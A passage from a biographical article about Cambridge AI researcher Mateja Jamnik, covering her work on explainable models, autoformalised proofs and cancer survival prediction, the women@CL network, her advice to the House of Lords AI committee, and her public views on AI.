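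The method's task accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the ordinary concept embedding model's. In a study, 20 participants accepted a sub-concept as an example of its parent, or as the same thing, 68% of the time, compared with 4% for random words. They agreed that an image showed the named sub-concept 55% of the time, compared with 1% for random images. The labels are clearly better than random ones, but a user who relied on them would often find that they did not fit the image. The sub-concept accuracy scores on the other datasets are somewhat inflated, because Hill and colleagues left out any sub-concept that did not match one on a list prepared in advance.

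### From informal mathematics to formal proof

DIAMOND needed a person to supply the main idea of a proof. Since 2022 Jamnik's group has used large language models to generate such ideas and theorem provers to check them.

Much of this work depends on autoformalisation, the automatic translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a form that a theorem prover can check. According to Jamnik, Yuhuai Wu was first author of the 2022 paper in which she and her co-authors used large language models for this translation. Jiang led several of the papers that followed, including Thor, which combines a language model with automated theorem provers.

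Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, start with a problem stated both in ordinary language and formally. Take the theorem that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The first step is to draft an informal proof, which can come from a person or a language model. One such proof begins with a square, which cannot be negative:

(a − 5/28)² ≥ 0

Multiplying out and then multiplying by 28 gives 28a² − 10a + 25/28 ≥ 0. Since 25/28 is less than 1, the theorem follows.

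Next, a language model turns the draft into a sketch in the language of Isabelle. The sketch states the intermediate claims in order but leaves gaps where their proofs should be. The researchers give the model examples in which each piece of the informal proof comes directly before its formal counterpart. Finally, an automated prover tries to fill the gaps. Each gap is a much smaller problem than the original theorem, and Isabelle checks the result.

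The draft can contain errors as long as it leads to a useful sketch, since a bad step will normally leave a gap that the prover cannot fill. On a collection of competition problems, the sketches raised the automated prover's success rate from 20.9% to 39.3%. This was a large gain in 2022, although AI systems have since gone far beyond competition problems.

Later researchers have varied this method. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) describes a version for logic puzzles and similar tasks that makes several independent drafts, discards those that fail when a solver runs them, and combines the remaining answers. This addresses the risk that a formal statement doesn't mean the same thing as the original problem, which a theorem prover can't detect by checking the proof. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* avoids this risk by assuming that a correct formal statement is already available, but a system that translates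 the problem itself can't make that assumption.

In December 2025 Jamnik described to Starreveld a more ambitious neurosymbolic method, which combines learning from data with explicit rules or logic. It has a theorem prover, a proof checker and a "conjecturer", which proposes new statements to prove. The researchers choose target theorems that the system cannot yet prove. The conjecturer starts with easy statements, and those that most improve the system's performance on the targets become examples for slightly harder ones. Jamnik would like mathematicians to take part by judging which conjectures are interesting.

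She saw two obstacles: language models could do a lot of informal mathematics but "can't provide correctness guarantees", and there were too few theorems and proofs in formal languages to train on. She also thought it made no sense for academics to compete with companies such as OpenAI on computing power. She believed universities should work on fundamental problems, and that a company scaling up their ideas would be a sign of success.

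Ten months later, in October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a formal version for the theorem prover Lean, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems, and specialists had worked on it for years.

Jamnik's remark about guarantees still holds, because the guarantee comes from Lean and not from the language model. The result also supports her case for combining the two. Her remark about data has held up less well. Formal proofs may still be scarce, but AI produced a machine-checked proof of a major open problem within a year. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, a lecture given that month, Williamson (2026) called the recent progress "both surprising and confronting".

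Jamnik helped organise a workshop on these changes in Leiden in September 2025. The organisers' article, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026), reports that some participants welcomed computers that would free them from the tedious parts of writing proofs, while others thought those parts might be essential to the craft.

The article is mainly about who will control the tools. Commelin and colleagues want mathematicians to build open-source systems with community oversight, and to set licences that protect libraries of formal proofs from commercial use without attribution. They also suggest that mathematicians own the benchmarks, and that teaching focus more on posing problems and criticising arguments. These proposals look more urgent after October 2026, when a private company produced the landmark proof. However, Commelin and colleagues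 do not explain who would pay for academic systems that could compete.

They also call for a "living statement" of ethical principles, which some participants began to draft at the workshop. In June 2026 Peter Woit's *End of Civilization News* (2026) announced the release of a Leiden Declaration, whose name suggests a connection with that draft.

### Predicting survival from cancer data

Jamnik applies the group's methods to personalised cancer medicine, where doctors need to understand a model's output before they can act on it. She also advises the NHS on cancer innovation. One difficulty is that a single patient's data take very different forms. A scanned tissue slide is an enormous image, while measurements of genes and other molecules fill a table.

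Konstantin Hemker led the development of HEALNet with Simidjievski and Jamnik. They first released the work in 2023 and presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. The network keeps a shared internal summary of the patient and updates it from each type of data in turn. If a patient has no tissue slide, the network can skip that update and use the rest. A common alternative is to train a separate network for each type of data and combine the results at the end, but this can miss connections between the types.

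The researchers tested how well HEALNet predicted survival from tissue slides and molecular data, using four cancer datasets from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research archive. It performed better than other networks that learn to combine data types in a single training process, and substantially better than models that used only one type. It still worked well when some types were missing, which matters in hospitals because few patients have had every test.

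Combining the data improved predictions for patients in an archive, but it would take a study in a clinic to show whether the predictions help doctors make better decisions. Jamnik's Department of Defense project with the Cambridge oncologist Jean Abraham is closer to that setting. It runs until 2027 and aims to predict how breast cancer patients will respond to treatment, whether they will relapse early and how long they will survive.

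## The women@CL network, advice to government, honours and public views

In 2003, the year she became a lecturer, Jamnik and Ursula Martin founded women@CL, a UK network for women in computing research. Martin, who was a professor at Queen Mary University of London when the network launched, had also studied the use of computers to create mathematical proofs.

Jamnik had no female lecturers during her undergraduate degree. She told Kacunko (2024), in *The Female Frontier*, that this makes a student feel like an exception who has to work harder. However, in *Computer scientist and a woman*, an undated University of Cambridge article from her years as a lecturer, she said that gender had never felt like an issue when she was a student. The shortage of women struck her more as she finished her doctorate and looked for others with similar ambitions.

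Women@CL officially launched in December 2004. Women then made up one in four PhD students in computing, one in eight researchers and one in 20 professors, according to The Register's *Cambridge launches mentor group for women tech researchers* (2004). Part of that decline may have reflected conditions when the professors of 2004 trained, many years earlier. A lack of ambition was an unlikely explanation, since 33% of the women wanted a leadership role, compared with 22% of the men. Martin complained that schemes to attract women concentrated on schools and undergraduate courses and petered out after that, whereas Women@CL was for women who had already chosen research.

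EPSRC provided most of the early money. Microsoft's and Intel's Cambridge laboratories, the British Computer Society, the university and Newnham College also contributed, and Jamnik later raised funds from Google, Facebook and IBM. The network held its first event after the launch at Queen Mary on 20 December, according to Onrec's *Sisters are doing IT for themselves*. It went on to hold national meetings, some on technical subjects and others on careers, and to provide mentoring. In Cambridge, early-career women gave lunchtime talks about their work in universities, industry or start-ups. Any computer science researcher or PhD student at a UK university could also apply to the network for £150 towards childcare during a computer science conference.

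Jamnik says she was director from 2003 to 2014, but The Register called Martin the director at the launch, so the two may have shared the post. In February 2014 Cambridge hosted the first Oxbridge Women in Computer Science Conference, according to OxWoCS's *Oxbridge Women in CS Conference*, and women@CL still helps to run this annual event. The University of Cambridge now describes women@CL as a network for female and non-binary students, researchers and staff in its computer science department, a narrower role than the national one it began with. The network held a 20th anniversary event in March 2024.

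It is hard to tell how much the network achieved. Jamnik writes in her curriculum vitae that many UK universities copied its programme and that the British Computer Society adopted part of it, but she doesn't name the universities. The best outside evidence is a prize citation from the Royal Society (2016), which credited women@CL with having "started to change the culture in computing departments nationwide" but gave no supporting figures. There appears to be no published evaluation. A useful one would compare how many women stayed in research at departments with and without such a programme.

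The citation was for the first Athena Prize, which the Royal Society created to recognise work on diversity in science. The main prize went to the London Mathematical Society's Women in Mathematics Committee, and Jamnik was one of five runners-up. She describes the award correctly in her list of honours, but some official biographies don't mention that she was a runner-up. For example, the Home Office Science Advisory Council's *Member Biographies* states that the Royal Society "awarded her the Athena Prize".

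### The House of Lords inquiry into AI

From July 2017 to April 2018 Jamnik was Specialist Adviser to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. She told Starreveld that the government had commissioned the committee's report, *AI in the UK* (2018), but according to that report the House of Lords appointed the committee itself, on 29 June 2017. The Lords also choose the subjects of such temporary inquiries. In 2025 their Liaison Committee picked four from 45 proposals, according to Randalls Monitoring's *Lords Special Inquiry Committees* (2025). Jamnik may have made the mistake because many of the AI committee's recommendations were addressed to the government.

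A specialist adviser helps committee members with a subject they may not know well. House of Commons rules (UK Parliament, 2022) allow committees to appoint advisers to supply information that is not readily available or to explain complex matters. The job in the Lords seems similar. In *Lessons from the House of Lords Select Committee on Charities*, Chapman (2017) recalls that she gave the peers a presentation and was then interviewed before they appointed her as their adviser.

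Lord Clement-Jones chaired the AI committee, which had 13 members. It received 223 written submissions and questioned 57 witnesses between October and December 2017. Jamnik went with members to the AI company DeepMind in September and to Cambridge in November, where they visited Microsoft's research laboratory, two start-ups and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

One of the committee's main concerns was intelligible AI, meaning systems whose decisions people can understand. It distinguished two ways to achieve this. The first, technical transparency, lets experts inspect how a system was built, for example by reading its source code. This may not reveal why the system made a particular decision, because that also depends on the data it received. The second, explainability, means that the system itself provides the information and logic behind a decision in a form suited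 to the person asking. The owner of a self-driving car might want to know why it chose a certain route, while a crash investigator would need far more detail.

Witnesses disagreed about how much of this to require. Some thought it unrealistic to hold AI to a higher standard than human decisions, which can be just as hard to follow. Others warned that using only methods people fully understood would limit what AI could do. A group from Edinburgh that included Alan Bundy, Jamnik's former supervisor, called decisions made by deep learning "completely unintelligible". They proposed licensing critical systems that passed standard tests, regardless of how the systems worked internally.

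The committee was stricter. It accepted that full technical transparency might be impossible for some systems, but wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent ones where safety was at stake, even if they were less accurate. For decisions with a substantial effect on someone's life, it considered a system unacceptable unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation". Where deep neural networks could not yet do this, their use might have to be delayed. The committee asked the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a new government advisory body, to write guidance with the Alan Turing Institute and standards organisations. Intelligibility is also one of the five principles the committee suggested for a national AI code. UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018) lists all five.

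The Edinburgh proposal and the committee's requirement deal with different problems. Tests can show how often a system is right, but they give a patient or a loan applicant little help in challenging a particular decision. An accurate explanation can help with that. The committee did not define "full and satisfactory", and later work by Jamnik's group shows why a definition would be difficult. A concept-based model can display a sensible list of reasons while also relying on information that isn't on the list.

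The Data Protection Bill then before Parliament also had a gap. It protected people from significant decisions made solely by automated means, but Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, pointed out that few highly significant decisions are fully automated. Software that helps officials detect child abuse, for example, could influence what they do without triggering the safeguards. Veale wanted the law to cover such cases, as a 2016 French law did for public bodies, and the committee shared his concern.

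The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence thanks Jamnik for her assistance but does not credit any recommendation to her. Explainable AI became one of her main research topics, but this does not show that she influenced these recommendations, because intelligibility also came up repeatedly in the evidence and on the visits. The contribution of the other specialist adviser, Angélica Agredo Montealegre, is easier to identify because the committee published her history of government AI policy as an appendix.

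The Lords returned to the subject in December 2020. UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence says new Lords report* (2020) describes their review of what the government had done since 2018. The Lords concluded that AI policy still needed better coordination and that the government should move from deciding on ethical principles to putting them into practice.

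### Present appointments and other honours

Jamnik's main current or recent appointments outside her professorship are:

| Body | Role | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Home Office Science Advisory Council | Member | Since 2025 |
| European Research Council | Chair of a Starting Grant panel | 2025 call |
| NHS Cancer Programme | Member of its Innovation Expert Advisory Group | Since 2019 |
| Centre for Human-Inspired AI, Cambridge | Member of the steering committee | Since 2023 |
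| AI doctoral training centre, Manchester and Cambridge | Director of responsible research and innovation | Grant runs 2024–2032 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Associate fellow | Since 2018, but see below |

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, immigration and security, has a science council that gives independent advice, mainly through the department's Chief Scientific Adviser. According to the Home Office, members serve three-year terms, attend quarterly meetings and give up to 20 paid days a year. Jamnik must have joined in the first half of 2025. She was not among the members at the January meeting, when the council was planning to recruit at least six more people (Home Office Science Advisory Council, 2025). She attended the June meeting, when the council welcomed eight new members.

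In the December 2025 interview she describes herself as "responsible for AI" on the council. This probably refers to her expertise, as other council members also work on AI. Helen Margetts of Oxford, for instance, was leading the council's review of the department's AI research in January 2025. The June minutes don't attribute any advice to Jamnik.

In 2018, Jamnik first sat on a panel for the European Research Council's Starting Grants, which fund early-career researchers. She returned in 2021 and was deputy chair in 2023. The Home Office council's 2026 biography describes her time as chair in the past tense, so that job appears to be over. The Centre for Human-Inspired AI's website has a page for Jamnik, but the date she joined its steering committee comes from her curriculum vitae. The details of the NHS and training centre roles, which were current in 2024, also come from her curriculum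 vitae.

It is less clear whether Jamnik still holds the Leverhulme fellowship. One of her lists of honours gives its end date as 2021, but her 2024 curriculum vitae lists it as continuing. Her home page also lists it as current, and she must have updated that page in 2025 or later because it mentions the Home Office council. The fellowship has therefore probably continued, unless she left an old line in place when she added the council.

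Her few other honours include a full Muttart Foundation scholarship at Trent University and a nomination for Woman of the Year in Slovenia in 2007. She also counts among them an invitation to give a TEDx talk in Klagenfurt, Austria, in September 2016, on whether machines can think like people. She told Kacunko that the training in making science accessible, which she received for the talk, had influenced all her later teaching.

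### Public views on AI

Jamnik has talked about AI in the media since at least 2017. That October she discussed the film *Blade Runner 2049* on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme, and in January 2018 she spoke on *Woman's Hour* about how AI might affect women's work. She thinks researchers share responsibility for how the public sees AI.

She has argued most consistently that people need reasons for an AI system's answers. In February 2024 she told Kacunko that deep learning models were "inherently black boxes", which take an input and predict an answer without explaining it. She wanted explanations so that people could make better decisions with the help of AI. Explanations already mattered in practice because doctors were using AI for diagnosis and treatment, and some courts were using it to recommend sentences.

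When Jamnik told Starreveld in December 2025 that language models lack guarantees, she also warned that people could not just deploy such methods where safety was at stake, especially in decisions about people, as in medicine. No theorem prover can check a prediction of how long a cancer patient will live, so a doctor may get at most an explanation and evidence of how often the model has been right. It is therefore easier to see how the neurosymbolic methods she favours would work in mathematics than in medicine.

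She also told Kacunko that the public's questions had changed. When AI first did impressive things, people worried that machines would take over the world in "Terminator-style affairs". By 2024 some of that fear remained, but she thought people had accepted AI as part of life and were asking more about privacy, security, ethics and how to make the technology benefit humanity. She believed society had to embrace it. She did not say in these remarks how likely she considers a takeover.

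In her 2025 interview, Jamnik was optimistic about Europe. She said that it had strong fundamental research, money for joint projects and close connections between researchers, and that it could lead on AI regulation and safety. She did not say which rules she had in mind. Her case is stronger for research than for regulation, since good laboratories and easy collaboration don't by themselves give Europe influence over companies elsewhere.

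Her views on the larger dangers of AI are harder to establish. On 23 February 2021 she joined a panel called "Is AI a Threat?" at the Cambridge Union, the university's debating society. Her curriculum vitae lists the title and date but not what she argued. In 2018 the Lords committee she advised described the real risks of AI as "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines, but that was the peers' judgement. The 2026 article she co-wrote after the Leiden workshop is about mathematics and does not settle the question either.
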